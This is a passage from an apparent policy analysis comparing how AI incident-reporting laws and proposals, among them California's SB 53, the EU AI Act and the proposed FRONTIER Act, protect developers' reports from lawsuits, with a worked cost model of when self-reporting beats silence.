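| California's SB 53 | Exemption from public-records law | Lawsuits, and fines based on the report |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | At least the usual exemption for trade secrets | Lawsuits, and fines based on the report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Confidentiality | Lawsuits, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
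| Federal practices of October 2026 | None of their own | Lawsuits, fines and publicity |
| Memorandum of 7 December 2026 | Whatever bar on regulatory use or reduced penalties each agency adopts | Lawsuits, state and foreign regulators, and a change of policy |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A confidential reporting channel | Lawsuits, and a possible order to suspend the model |
| Latta amendment (proposed) | Antitrust exemption, as an affirmative defence | Every other kind of claim |
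| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Promises between members | Everyone who is not a member |

None of these AI incident laws and proposals prevents a detailed report from being used in a private lawsuit. CIRCIA and Australia's Cyber Security Act both do so for the reports they cover. Victims of cyberattacks therefore have the strongest existing protection for incident reports, while AI developers have almost none.

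### Whether to require reports or protect them

Before any of these laws existed, Kolt and colleagues suggested in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that lawmakers shield developers from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", because developers are reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure.

How much this would help depends on what "arising from" means. If it covers only claims about the act of reporting, the protection resembles CISA 2015 and would not affect the university's lawsuit. If it covers any liability that the report helps to prove, the protection comes close to CIRCIA's exclusion of reports from court. The proposal's reasoning supports the wider meaning, since companies mainly fear what a report would prove.

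The paper also suggests a way to make voluntary reporting more reliable. Developers would pay money into a fund when they joined and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith. Without legal protection, the deposit would have to be as large as the $105 million penalty in the earlier example, but with limited protection, almost any deposit would be enough to make reporting the better choice. A deposit has an advantage over a fine because the government already holds the money and doesn't have to win a lawsuit to collect it. But a developer that expected to have something to hide could decline to join.

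LawAI thinks that voluntary reporting has failed, and wants mandatory reports followed by investigation. The events of 2026 support this view a good deal. Developers could have publicly described their near misses in the spring, but did not. Much of what the public learned later came from victims, researchers and governments, or from companies that already faced questions. Companies with the most to hide also disclose the least when reporting is voluntary.

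These events are weaker evidence that protection wouldn't work. The developers who stayed quiet in the spring had no legal protection for a voluntary report, so supporters of a safe harbor would also have predicted their silence. The events aren't a fair test of mandatory reporting either, because California's law covered so few incidents. Both sides can accept what the summer did show, which is that voluntary reporting without protection produces few early warnings.

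GovAI does not treat the two approaches as alternatives. Its September brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use
- investigate sufficiently serious incidents independently
- specify which data developers must keep, and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator
- pilot safe harbors that encourage candid, early reports
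- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The pilot is a sensible way to test an uncertain policy, provided somebody measures the results. The duty to preserve data would help both sides of the dispute by giving investigators something to check a report against and leaving injured people with evidence if the law kept the report itself out of court. Tracing agents would help people who don't know whose agent harmed them, and would make companies that don't report incidents more likely to be found out.

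Wei and Heim propose a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting after studying nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident broadly enough to include near misses, and its summary distinguishes the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Reporting can be compulsory for serious events and voluntary for minor ones. But AI developers would then have to decide whether an event met the threshold, often before they understood it. A company that reports an event voluntarily should not be punished if the report turns out to have been compulsory, as long as it met the deadline.

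### Combining a duty with protection

A legislature could enact the division suggested earlier between an open notice and a protected report. Within 72 hours, the developer would have to send a short notice, under its own name, to the government and anyone affected. It would then have to send a detailed report, perhaps within the 60 days that the EU's code allows after an incident is resolved. The law would protect the detailed report as CIRCIA does, but claimants and regulators could freely use the notice and would still have access to the underlying evidence.

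Using the invented figures, suppose the company pays a reduced fine of $2 million for reporting itself. The university learns from the notice whom to sue, which raises its chance of winning from the 20% assumed for a protected report to 30%, so the company expects to pay $9 million in damages. Customers also learn about the incident, so the company loses $8 million in business. Reporting therefore costs $19 million in total. Silence costs $12 million plus a fifth of the legal penalty for hiding an incident, so that penalty has to exceed $35 million for reporting to cost less.

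Fines under the state laws are far below this, at $1 million to $3 million. The EU's maximum exceeds it for any developer with more than about $1.2 billion in annual revenue. The EU has therefore already enacted a large enough penalty but lacks the protection. The American memorandum offers some protection, but US penalties are too small. Either could add what it lacks, though this would probably be easier for the EU, where the Commission could begin by announcing how much it will reduce a fine for a company that reports itself.

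In the United States, only Congress can protect incident reports in every court. A state can exclude a report from its own courts, but courts in other states would not have to follow its rule, and federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims. A developer whose agents can reach any server in the country cannot know where it will be sued. The FRONTIER Act could borrow CIRCIA's exclusion of reports from every federal and state court, along with its exception for records the company did not create for the report. It would also need to extend the protection to the company's internal investigation, or developers would have the same reason as Capital One to keep the full account from their own engineers.
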